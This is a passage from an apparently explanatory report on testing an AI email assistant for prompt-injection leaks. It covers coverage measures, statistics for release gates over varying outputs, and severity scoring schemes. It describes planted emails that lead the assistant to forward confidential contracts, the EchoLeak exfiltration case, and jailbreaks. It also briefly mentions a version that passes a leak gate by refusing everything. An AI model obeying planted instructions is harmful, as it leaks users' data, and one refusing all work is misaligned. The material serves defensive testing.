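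RACC's sensitivity to jailbreaks is less certain. After varying the settings on Vicuna, Wei and colleagues wrote that jailbreaks consistently added more coverage than ordinary harmful prompts, but their tables show the reverse in 39 of 48 combinations of criterion, setting and benchmark. Kim and colleagues' criticism of an earlier study also applies here, because RACC's evaluation assumes which test suites should have higher coverage, and a measure can reproduce that ranking without helping anyone find a failure.

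The directions may also represent a prompt's topic more than its harmfulness. RACC calculates them from harmful prompts alone, so they capture how harmful prompts differ from one another, not necessarily how they differ from harmless ones. In one case study, the prompt that contributed most to pairwise coverage was a harmless question about how the model protects user data from hackers. It scored above the threshold on 24 directions and so covered 276 pairs.

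Topic coverage is still useful. In suites of 100 prompts, going from two harm categories to ten raised RACC's average score by 52% but barely changed the neuron measures. However, when Wei and colleagues calibrated RACC on two categories and tested it with prompts from two others, the score was 25% lower than with prompts from the calibration categories. A suite of new kinds of attack could therefore score lower than one that repeats the calibration topics. For example, if the calibration prompts were about weapons and harassment, a planted request to forward a contract to the legal department might add little to the score.

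### Whether coverage predicts failures

Wei and colleagues came closest to testing this. They mixed successful and failed jailbreaks, 70% of them failures, and ranked batches by the coverage they added. They then scored each ranking by how early the successes appeared. RACC averaged 0.66 and the neuron measures averaged 0.56, while a random order would score about 0.5. Higher RACC coverage was a modest guide to which attacks had worked. All the attacks came from an already tested collection, so the experiment doesn't show that raising coverage leads a fuzzer to new failures.

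RACC did better at ranking useful tests first. In a SorryBench pool where half the prompts were harmless or paraphrased, useful tests made up 70% of the first half of RACC's ranking. The figure for the neuron measures was 25%, worse than the 50% or so expected from picking at random. A team with thousands of generated prompts could use RACC to decide which to run first.

It could do so only by using the model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to their models over the internet generally don't provide. If our email assistant uses a commercial model, its developers will have to measure coverage some other way. Wei and colleagues also didn't test any model larger than 13 billion parameters.

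### Counting what surrounds the model

Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, argue for combining coverage measures that depend on a network's structure with ones that don't. Measures that don't depend on structure work with any model, and their results remain comparable when the developer replaces the model.

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of attack categories that the suite includes. SorryBench, for example, has 44 categories of harmful request. Halfway through the jailbreak ranking, RACC's order had reached about 37 of them and the neuron measures' order about 33. But a tester who has the category labels can choose a prompt from each without examining the model. Testers can also measure coverage against a list of documented claims. LEST, for example, found relevant tests for 17 of 29 testable safety claims.

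Test coverage for agents can be measured in a way closer to code coverage, because ordinary software controls their actions and can log them. A team can count which tools the assistant called, which permissions it used and which sequences of calls it made. Six tools allow 1,296 sequences of four calls, most of them pointless, so it makes more sense to list the routes by which an attacker's text could cause data to leave the company.

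Suppose the assistant can search the mailbox, read a message, open a file, share a file, send a message and create a calendar invitation. An attacker's text can enter through a message, an attachment, an invitation or a sender's display name. Data can leave through a sent message, a shared file or an invitation. Pairing each of the four ways in with each of the three ways out gives 12 routes. The counts below are invented.

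| What the team counts | Covered | Where the list comes from | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools called | 6 of 6 | Configuration | Nothing |
| Permissions used | 6 of 7 | Access token | Deleting mail |
| Documented promises tested | 3 of 5 | Product documentation | Two promises about attachments |
| Attack categories tried | 7 of 8 | A list the team chose | Instructions in another language |
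| Routes from entrance to exit | 2 of 12 | Entrances and exits the team identified | Ten routes, including all those that begin in an attachment |

Full tool coverage hides the largest gap in this suite. Ordinary requests made the assistant use every tool, but the planted instructions appeared only in message text, and none of them was to share a file. The permission to delete mail went unused, and no tool needs it, so the team should remove it instead of writing a test for it.

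A fuzzer could use the same list of routes to identify and save any email that gets the assistant further along a route than earlier emails did, even if the assistant doesn't reach the end.

Even if the team fills every row by adding one planted email for each missing route, the suite can still miss leaks. It tests each route with only one wording, and an attacker can choose from many others. If every route leaks on 5% of runs, a suite that tries each of the 12 routes once has a 54% chance of finding no leak. The oracle can also miss a leak that a test causes.

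The lists may be incomplete. A compiler can list every branch in the image parser, and the assistant's configuration lists its tools, but people have to think of the entrances, exits and attack categories. They might miss an attack that splits an instruction across two emails, or one in which the assistant writes a summary that persuades the user to send the contract personally, which uses none of the three exits in the table.

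## Deciding whether a version passes when outputs vary

The image parser's release gate needs to run the forty-byte file only once, because a second run would almost certainly give the same result. If the new version crashes, the gate blocks it. The email assistant's results vary from run to run, so one run without a leak is weak evidence that a fix worked, and one leak doesn't show that a new version is worse than the old one. The team has to estimate how often each version fails, decide how large an increase in the failure rate it will accept, and do enough runs to detect a larger one.

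### Why the same email gives different results

Most of the variation comes from sampling, the random draw of each token. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours probable tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the output should be the same every time.

On a shared server, the same prompt often gives different outputs even at temperature zero. The server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order slightly affects the total. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference this small can decide which one the software picks, and all the later text builds on that choice. The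 assistant's behaviour can therefore depend on how busy the server was. Also, if the product runs at a higher temperature, tests at temperature zero measure the assistant at a setting that customers don't use.

The assistant's tools also add variation. A mailbox search returns different messages as new mail arrives, and a slow calendar server may time out. Testers can remove much of this variation by restoring the same test mailbox before every run.

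Teams have less control over a model that another company hosts. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a technical report on testing agents, illustrates this with an agent that routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday because the provider has replaced the model without notice. Some providers let customers request a fixed version of a model. Where they don't, a team can detect a replacement only by rerunning the same tests on an assistant it hasn't changed.

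### Why retrying a failed test is dangerous

Conventional software has flaky tests too. Bhardwaj cites research that attributes 2% to 16% of test failures in large projects to flakiness. Developers treat a flaky test as a defect and try to remove its cause, for example by making the test wait for a slow server. Until they find the cause, they often rerun the test and accept the code if any run passes.

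In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) compare varying agent results to flaky tests and note that a developer may be unable to tell a real defect from the effects of random sampling or a problem in the environment. But if a planted email causes even an occasional leak, that is a real defect, because an attacker needs only one success. Suppose an email causes a leak on 30% of runs. If the team runs the test up to three times and accepts any clean run, the assistant will pass about 97% of the time. The team should instead keep every result and count the leaks.

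### What a hundred clean runs show

If the assistant never leaks in 100 runs with planted emails, its true leak rate may still be above zero. At a true rate of 1%, it would complete 100 runs without a leak 37% of the time.

Statisticians express the remaining doubt as an upper bound. The 95% upper bound is the leak rate at which so clean a result would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For 100 runs, that rate p satisfies:

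(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

The solution is just under 3%. A handy approximation for any number of clean runs is 3 divided by that number.

The same arithmetic gives the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. At a leak rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the leak rate | Chance that 100 independent attempts succeed at least once at that rate |
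|---|---|---|
| 35 | 8.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

Even if an assistant passes a hundred runs, an attacker with a hundred attempts could therefore still be almost certain to break it at least once. Whether this matters depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Sending a hundred emails takes little effort, but that many strange messages may attract attention.

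Dohndorf's *Tiberius* describes a Java testing library with more than 200 stored attacks. In one example, the library runs every attack 35 times, and the test passes only if none succeeds. For any single attack, passing leaves an upper bound of about 8% on its success rate. The requirement is very strict for the whole collection, since 200 attacks make 7,000 runs. An assistant that failed on one run in a thousand would fail this test 99.9% of the time. A zero-failure rule also becomes harder to pass whenever someone adds a test, which gives developers a reason not to add any.

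### When repeated runs are not independent

These calculations assume that every run has the same chance of failing and that no run affects another. Bhardwaj lists several reasons these assumptions may not hold. A provider may store its answer to a request and reuse it whenever the request is repeated, so a hundred runs give no more information than one. It may also slow down a tester who sends many requests, which can change what the tools return, or update the model halfway through the test.

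The choice of emails can cause a bigger problem. Suppose the 100 clean runs came from ten planted emails, each tried ten times. If the assistant always treats a given email the same way, the nine repeats of each email add no information, so the team has only ten results and the upper bound rises from 3% to 26%. In practice the bound will lie between the two, depending on how much results vary between runs of the same email and how much they vary between emails.

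NIST's *New Report*, which announced the agency's guide to statistical models for AI evaluation (AI 800-3) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, which evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. NIST's analysis of 22 models on three benchmarks found pairs of models that might differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

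The guide recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each language model. These statistical models can separate variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. The language models tested averaged roughly 83% on both of two sets of reasoning puzzles, but their results varied in different ways. On puzzles about simple tables, a model tended to give consistent results on each question but do much better on some questions than on others. On logic puzzles, results varied more between runs of the same question. A team gains more from adding planted emails if its results vary like those on the table puzzles, and more from repeating runs if they vary like those on the logic puzzles. The statistical models need extra assumptions, and a small team can get most of the benefit by using many emails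 and running each one a few times.

An attacker's attempts aren't independent either. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, took five attacker goals from AgentDojo's simulated office and tried each attack 25 times on an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% when an attack counted as successful if any of its 25 attempts worked, so testing each attack only once understates the risk. But if every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, at least one in 25 would almost certainly have worked, so some attacks must have succeeded on most attempts and others hardly ever.

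Applying the formula for independent attempts to an average success rate therefore exaggerates how much an attacker gains by resending the same emails. It can also understate the danger from an attacker who rewrites an email after each failure, as Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search did later in 2025. Models and attacks have changed since the institute's test, but testers should still estimate the risks from resending and rewriting separately.

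(The institute's name has changed again since it became CAISI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* gives it as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

### How many runs it takes to compare two versions

A release decision usually involves comparing a new version with the old one. For example, the old assistant leaked on about 5% of runs, and the team wants to know whether the new one leaks on 10%. Chance differences between the two sets of runs can hide a real increase or make it look as if there was one. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) describes power analysis as the way to control false negatives, which here are real increases that the test misses. Power is the chance that the test detects an increase of a given size.

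The standard approximation for the number of runs per version is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two leak rates, and z₁ sets the false-alarm rate. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, and the test reports a difference in either direction 5% of the time when the versions are equally good. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. With leak rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 runs of each version.

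A team that only wants to know whether the new version is worse can use a one-sided test, which needs about 340 runs per version. Large changes take far fewer runs to detect. The fall from 93% to 71% in Bhardwaj's illustration would take 44 runs per version. Small changes in rare failures take many more. Telling a 1% leak rate from a 2% one takes about 2,300 runs per version, even though the second assistant leaks twice as often.

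False alarms add up when a team runs many tests. If each of 200 tests has a 5% false-alarm rate, the team should expect ten false alarms per release even when the assistant has not changed. Developers who investigate ten alarms and find nothing will soon start ignoring alarms.

The Holm-Bonferroni method, which Bhardwaj uses, is a standard correction for running many tests. It sorts the tests by p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if nothing had changed. With 200 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/200, the next below 0.05/199, and so on until one fails to meet its limit. This keeps the chance of any false alarm across the suite to at most 5%, but the stricter limits require more runs. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% on a single test at the strictest limit takes about 1,100 runs per version instead of 430.

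Treating the first alarm as a reason to retest often takes fewer runs. If the team repeats only the flagged tests with fresh runs, the ten false alarms fall to an average of 0.5. This raises the risk of missing real problems, since a test with 80% power detects the same worsening twice in a row only 64% of the time. Alternatively, the team can base the gate on one overall leak rate across all the planted emails and use the individual results to find the cause of any worsening.

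Official guidance partly addresses this decision. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft guide to choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from countries including the US and the UK, built on that draft in *Best Practice* (2026). It recommends power analysis and weighing the number of test items and trials against the budget. But it excludes adversarial testing and tests of agents, so it doesn't cover when a team should block an email assistant.

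### A release gate, step by step

The team should first establish a baseline by measuring the failure rate of the version now in use, with fresh runs rather than results from the fuzzing that discovered the emails. A fuzzer saves an email because it succeeded, perhaps by luck. If the email works on only 10% of runs, a record of one success in one attempt will make the next version look far safer even if nothing has changed.

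Both versions must be tested with the same emails, mailbox and oracle. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep scoring criteria and graders the same in every comparison. Otherwise, a new grader could make the assistant appear to improve. Runs in which the test equipment broke down should be counted separately, because an assistant that never received the planted email can't be credited with resisting it.

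Next, the team chooses how much worsening it will tolerate. Zero tolerance is impractical because no finite number of runs can prove that two versions are exactly equally safe. The choice depends on how much harm a leak would do and what benefits the new version offers, so the team should make it before seeing the results.

The gate then calculates a confidence interval for the change, a range that would contain the true change in 95% of repeated experiments. For two leak rates measured on separate sets of runs, an approximate interval is:

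(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Suppose the old assistant leaked on 20 of 1,000 runs (2%), and the team will tolerate a rise of up to two percentage points. The new version passes if the whole interval for the rise lies below two points and fails if it all lies above. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. The results below are invented.

| New version's leaks | Estimated rise, in points | 95% interval | Verdict |
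|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 300 runs | 1.0 | −1.1 to 3.1 | Inconclusive |
| 25 in 1,000 runs | 0.5 | −0.8 to 1.8 | Pass |
| 60 in 1,000 runs | 4.0 | 2.3 to 5.7 | Fail |

The third verdict prevents the common mistake of blocking a version only when the worsening is statistically significant. A gate with that rule would have let the 300-run version through. It is also easier to pass with fewer runs, which gives teams a reason to test less.

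Bhardwaj also uses three verdicts, based on a confidence interval for a single pass rate. In his example, an agent must pass at least 85% of the time and passes 90% of its runs. The lower end of the interval is 79% after 50 runs and 83% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs it just reaches 85%, so the agent passes. He uses the Wilson interval, which works better than the simple formula for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. With no failures, the simple formula would give an interval of zero width, implying that the pass rate is known exactly.

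His gate sends inconclusive results to a person, who may release the version anyway. That is reasonable for a slight drop in summary quality. For leaks, the default should be to hold the release until more runs give a conclusive result, because a busy reviewer is likely to approve a version that hasn't failed.

A gate that compares each version only with the one before it can also let the leak rate rise gradually. If the gate allows each release to add two points, ten releases can add twenty without a single failure. The team therefore also needs a fixed limit on the leak rate.

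In *Unit Tests for LLMs*, Fisher (2026) describes a simpler gate for a careers-advice chatbot. He ran 28 scenarios against the live application with Promptfoo and set the gate to fail if fewer than 60% passed, and he planned to raise the threshold to 80%. A low threshold was sensible at first because many failures were caused by flaws in the tests rather than bad answers. One good answer about roles in cybersecurity got full marks from the judge but failed because it contained only one of eight expected keywords.

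Using a single pass rate as a security gate would be dangerous. A required rate of 60% allows eleven of the 28 scenarios to fail, and even 80% allows five. Those five could be all the tests for leaks, and a version could still pass because it scored well on tone and accuracy. The email assistant needs a separate gate for leaks, and another for ordinary work so that a version can't pass by refusing everything.

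### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

If a team keeps adding runs after an inconclusive result and rechecks with an ordinary significance test each time, the false-alarm rate rises, because random variation can produce a significant result at any check. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the overall false-alarm rate is about 14%.

The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s with the sequential probability ratio test. The tester chooses an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one. After every run, the test updates a score that measures which rate fits the results better, and stops when the score crosses either of two thresholds.

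Suppose a leak rate of 5% is acceptable and 10% is not. A leak is twice as likely at 10% as at 5%, so each leak adds ln(2), or about 0.69, to the score. A clean run is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so each clean run adds ln(0.90/0.95), or about −0.054. One leak therefore cancels out about 13 clean runs.

The thresholds depend on the errors the team will accept. Let α be the chance of failing an acceptable assistant, and β the chance of passing an unacceptable one. With α = 5% and β = 10%:

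fail when the score reaches ln[(1 − β)/α] = ln(0.90/0.05) ≈ 2.89

pass when the score reaches ln[β/(1 − α)] = ln(0.10/0.95) ≈ −2.25

If the assistant never leaks, it passes after 42 runs. If it leaks on each of the first five runs, it fails at once. A test with the same error rates and a fixed number of runs would need about 220 every time. Wald's approximations give these averages:

| True leak rate | Average number of runs before stopping |
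|---|---|
| 0% | 42 |
| 5% | About 120 |
| 7% | About 170 |
| 10% | About 115 |
| 20% | About 30 |

The test takes longest on average when the true rate lies between the two chosen rates, and an individual test can run much longer than the average. Teams therefore set a maximum length and call the result inconclusive if the score is still between the thresholds at that point. The calculation above compares the assistant with fixed rates, so comparing it with a baseline whose rate is uncertain requires a more complex calculation.

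### What AgentAssay measured

Bhardwaj built AgentAssay to apply these methods to agents. He ran 7,605 trials with five models in three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and writing code) for a total of $227. When he compared testing methods, sequential testing needed 22 runs per check, compared with 100 for the fixed design.

The saving is arithmetically correct, but it is little evidence of how the method handles worse versions, because every agent in the comparison passed every run and Bhardwaj introduced no faults for the test to find. When every run passes, the score falls by the same amount each time and crosses the threshold at the same run, so the reported figure of 22 has no variation. With the settings in his worked example, the test would stop after 20 runs for an agent that never fails, and later for one close to the limit. The example gives average savings of 52% for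 an acceptable agent (52 runs) and 69% for an unacceptable one (34 runs), but his formulas give about 54 runs for both.

AgentAssay also summarizes each run as a "behavioral fingerprint", a set of 14 numbers that capture details such as which tools the agent used, how many steps it took and how long its answer was. A statistical test then checks whether the average fingerprint has changed. For the email assistant, this might show that a new version has started searching the whole mailbox before every summary, even though it hasn't leaked anything yet.

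Bhardwaj reports that this method detected changes 86% of the time, while tests of the pass rate detected none. He describes no deliberate change to the agents, so it is unclear how many of these detections were false alarms. A method that flags an unchanged agent 86% of the time would be useless for deciding whether a version passes. He says he is preparing experiments with deliberately worsened agents, which will be a much better test.

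AgentAssay claims a 100% saving from analysing recordings of earlier runs instead of running the agent. Recordings can show which tools the old version used or whether it broke a rule, but not how a new version responds to a planted email. Bhardwaj himself says that detecting whether a new version is worse requires fresh runs of it. AgentAssay is one independent researcher's technical report. The statistical methods it borrows are old and sound, but its evidence for the newer methods is weak.

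### What to run on every change, every night and before release

Cost limits how many times a team can run each scenario. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 100 runs of each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. His own short trials averaged about three cents each. For routine checks, he recommends at most 30 runs per scenario, which he considers enough to detect a 15-point drop in the pass rate. He recommends larger fixed samples before release.

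A reasonable schedule for the email assistant might look like this. The figures are invented and assume ten cents per run.

| When | Tests | Runs of the assistant | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | Tests of the ordinary code, filters replayed on recorded attacks, and 20 past leaks tried three times each | 60 | $6 |
| Every night | A sequential test on emails drawn at random from the whole library | 42 to 400 | $4 to $40 |
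| Before release | The full comparison with the baseline, new fuzzing, and human testers | 6,000 | $600, plus the testers' time |

The tests that run on every change should be quick and mostly deterministic. Dohndorf's library saves successful attacks in a file and replays them against a filter without calling the model again. These replays cost almost nothing and give the same result each time if the filter is deterministic, but they test only the filter. Fisher likewise runs simple text checks before paying for a judge.

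Three tries per past leak will catch an old failure that has fully returned. If an email causes a leak on half of all runs, three tries catch it 88% of the time, but if it causes one on only 5% of runs, they catch it 14% of the time. A single leak shouldn't automatically block the change. If each run still has a 1% chance of leaking, at least one of the 60 runs will leak 45% of the time, even if the change had nothing to do with it. A better response is to rerun the email that leaked, perhaps 50 times, and compare the result with its earlier rate.

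The nightly test should include the version that customers are using, even when nobody has edited it, because the test may be the only warning that the provider has changed the model. Fisher designed a weekly run for this purpose, although he kept it switched off while he stabilised his code. With a 5% error rate, nightly tests of an assistant exactly at the acceptable limit would raise about 18 false alarms a year, so the team should confirm an alarm with a second set of runs before waking anyone.

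When the team runs the fuzzer again before release, the team should keep the newly found emails out of the comparison with the baseline. The fuzzer selected those emails because they worked on the new version, and the old version didn't go through the same search, so including them would make the new version look worse than the old one. If one of the emails causes the system to leak a contract in a substantial share of fresh runs, the team has a reason to hold the release regardless of the comparison.

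## Sorting, rating and reporting failures

Suppose a night of fuzzing has produced 40 emails that each made the assistant leak the test contract. Before fixing anything, the team needs to know how many different problems the emails represent, how urgent they are, and whether to report them outside the company. Conventional security teams have established procedures for these decisions, and AI developers have adopted some of them.

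### Shortening and grouping the failures

A tool can shorten an email the way it shortens the parser's crashing files, by deleting one sentence at a time. But a single run without a leak doesn't show that the deleted sentence was necessary. If the full email causes a leak on 60% of runs and the deletion makes no difference, there is only a 1% chance of five runs in a row without a leak, so after five the tool can safely put the sentence back. If the full email causes a leak on only 10% of runs, the tool needs 44 such runs for the same confidence, for every sentence. The tool should also compare success rates, because accepting any deletion after which the email still causes one leak can turn a reliable attack into an unreliable one.

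Grouping the assistant's failures is harder because, unlike the parser's crashes, they don't happen at a particular place in the code. The number of problems the team counts depends on what it chooses to compare, as in this invented example.

| Group the 40 emails by | Groups | Useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 40 | Regression tests |
| Trick in the text, such as a fake request from the legal department | 7 | Choosing seeds for the next round of fuzzing |
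| Route from entrance to exit | 2 | Finding the code that could block the leak |
| Kind of weakness | 1 | Planning, and warning other developers |

In conventional security, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues kinds of mistake, such as SQL injection, while a CVE number identifies one occurrence in a particular product. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating an AI flaw that nobody can patch as a class, like a CWE entry, and each specific implementation of the attack as a separate vulnerability, like a CVE entry. The CWE already has an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427.

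EchoLeak, a flaw in the workplace assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, closely resembles our assistant's failure and fits this scheme well. The company Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025), instructions planted in an email could make Copilot disclose confidential data without the user doing anything, and Microsoft released a fix in May. The flaw has its own number, CVE-2025-32711, but it is one instance of a class that remained after the fix. Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, in which the model reads private data and puts it into the address of a link to the attacker's server.

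Conventional security has flaws like this too. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, an insecure system for routing internet traffic that is too entrenched to replace. The industry patches against known attacks on them, adds safeguards that make new attacks harder, and relies on several layers of defence.

An article published by the trade association techUK (2025) argues that the CVE process won't work for AI because it was built for bugs in static lines of code. EchoLeak is a counterexample, since that flaw received a number, a score and a fix through the process. The objection is stronger for jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that works on models from four developers doesn't belong to any one product, and it's unclear whether a slightly reworded version counts as new.

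The proposal also leaves open whether the team has found 40 instances, 7 or 2. For its own bug list, the team can count two emails as the same failure if one repair would stop both. Suppose the developers block messages to unknown addresses and replay all 40 emails. If 31 stop working and the other 9 still cause leaks through calendar invitations, the team has two failures. This rule can mislead if the repair is a filter that only recognises the 31 texts, so the replay should include new rewordings of them.

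### What CVSS measures

Security teams usually rate urgency with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which converts a few judgements about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. Scores of 9.0 and above are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 are High, 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, and anything lower is Low. Some of the judgements are about how hard the attack is, based on whether it works over the internet, how complex it is, and whether it needs a login or an action by a user. Others are about the damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether data or actions can be trusted) and availability.

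Positive Technologies lists EchoLeak's score under version 3.1 of CVSS as 9.3. The attack works over the internet, has low complexity and needs no login or user action. It causes a high loss of confidentiality and a low loss of integrity, and it affects a system beyond the one that contains the flaw. The formula turns the damage into an impact value of 4.717 and the ease of attack into 3.887, then raises the total by 8% because a second system is affected:

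1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) ≈ 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3

Several of these inputs are hard to settle for a language model. The table recalculates the score with other answers.

| Change to EchoLeak's inputs | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | Critical |
| High attack complexity | 7.5 | High |
| The assistant and the exposed data count as one system | 8.2 | High |
| The user has to do something, such as click a link | 8.2 | High |
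| All three changes | 5.9 | Medium |

Version 3.1 defines complexity as low if the attacker can expect repeatable success, and high if success depends on conditions the attacker can't control. An injection that works on 30% of runs fits neither description neatly. Each attempt depends on chance, but an attacker who can send ten emails will almost certainly succeed at least once.

Deciding which system is affected is just as awkward. The weakness is in the model, the leaked contract is in the mailbox, and the program that sends the message connects them. One assessor might treat these as a single product and another as three systems. CVSS 4.0 replaces the yes-or-no question about a second system with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and to others, but assessors still have to decide where one system ends and another begins.

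Some serious harms get a base score of 0. For example, if a jailbreak gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, no system loses confidentiality, integrity or availability.

### Severity schemes built for AI

Microsoft (2023) extended its severity ratings to AI in August 2023. It rates prompt injection by the result of the attack. If an attacker can take another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user doing anything, the flaw is Critical. If the user has to click something, it is Important, the next level down. Microsoft doesn't count extracting a chatbot's standing instructions as a vulnerability, so the chatbot failure in NVISO's story would not qualify. Microsoft accepts reports of some harmful content, including weapons information that isn't readily available, but gives them no severity rating.

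OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, takes a more mathematical approach in its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), designed for agents. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current draft in March 2026. It starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and closes part of the gap to 10 according to how much freedom the agent has:

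uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

Each factor is 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

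Suppose our assistant reads each message as it arrives and forwards the contract without asking anyone. CVSS 4.0 gives a score of 8.7 to an attack that works over the internet, needs no login or user action, and does no damage beyond a serious loss of confidentiality. Using OWASP's definitions, reasonable values for the ten factors might be these.

| Factor | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | Sends mail without approval |
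| Tools | 0.5 | Can read and write, but only mail, files and calendar |
| Natural language | 1 | Text determines which tools it calls |
| Context | 0.5 | Relies on one user's mailbox |
| Varying behaviour | 1 | Gives different results for the same email |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs record its actions but not the reasons |
| Memory | 0.5 | Lasts for one session |
| Changing identity | 0 | Always uses the same account |
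| Other agents | 0 | Works alone |
| Self-modification | 0 | Can't change its own settings or tools |
| **Sum** | **5** | |

With a working demonstration, the uplift is 1.3 × 0.5 × 0.97, or 0.63. If the safeguards are weak, the score is 9.3, which is Critical. Microsoft's table gives the same rating.

The two schemes give different ratings once the team adds a filter that stops some attacks. OWASP's score falls to 7.7, or High, because the safeguards are now partial. Microsoft also considers how easy an attack is, but its table still lists a leak that requires no click as Critical. If the team instead makes the user approve every message with a click, Microsoft's rating drops to Important.

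The mitigation factor has a large effect on OWASP's result. Changing all ten factors from 0 to 1 would raise our assistant's score only from 8.7 to 10.0, while rating its safeguards "strong" would cut the score from 9.3 to 6.3. Since the highest possible score with strong safeguards is 6.7, no flaw behind them can rate above Medium. OWASP calls this value provisional and defines strong safeguards as validated and consistently enforceable. A team that tests its filter against a fixed set of attacks could easily believe that it meets this definition, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks show that this belief can be badly wrong.

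OWASP's ten sample flaws range from Low to Critical under CVSS alone, but after the uplift seven are Critical and three are High. Ratings this close together give a team little help in deciding what to fix first, though OWASP chose the examples to illustrate major risks and assumed weak safeguards. One example also appears to misapply CVSS, and if the scheme's own designers can make this mistake, ordinary assessors probably will too. The example marks the attack as needing user interaction because the attacker has to talk to the assistant, but that metric covers only interaction by people other than the attacker. Correcting it would raise the base score of 2.1.

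The two scoring systems treat unpredictability in opposite ways. Under CVSS 3.1, an attack that works only sometimes can count as more complex and therefore less severe, while OWASP's system adds points when the agent's behaviour varies. Both choices are defensible, since unreliable attacks are inconvenient for attackers and variable agents are difficult to defend. Neither formula includes the leak rate that the team measured over a thousand runs, so the team should state that rate and the number of runs next to the severity rating.

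OWASP itself warns against averaging scores or ranking flaws by decimals within a band. Its most useful advice is that when a finding's uplift is much larger than its CVSS score, developers should restrict the agent's tools, memory or autonomy before patching the flaw, because the main danger is the agent's freedom.

Jailbreaks need a different scale because the harm depends on what the attacker learns. In mid-2026, the US government cut off access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, reportedly because of a jailbreak that unlocked help with cyberattacks. When the model returned, Anthropic proposed a shared severity scale, and Quartz (2026) reported that the company was developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the scale as explicitly modelled on CVSS.

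Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Assessors score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily someone could find it. The sum of these scores sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. If the attacker gains nothing over existing tools, scoring stops at CJS-0.

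Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used logging library that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before any other tool could, its output would have rated highly. The same output today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This is a sensible way to measure what one jailbreak adds. But if several developers' models become equally dangerous when jailbroken, each developer can cite the others' models and rate its own jailbreak as adding little.

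### Who will accept a report

Conventional security researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the vendor privately, allow a limited time for a fix, and then publish. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how well 264 AI companies were prepared for this. It found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Companies that build models did better, with 8% having no channel and 48% mentioning AI.

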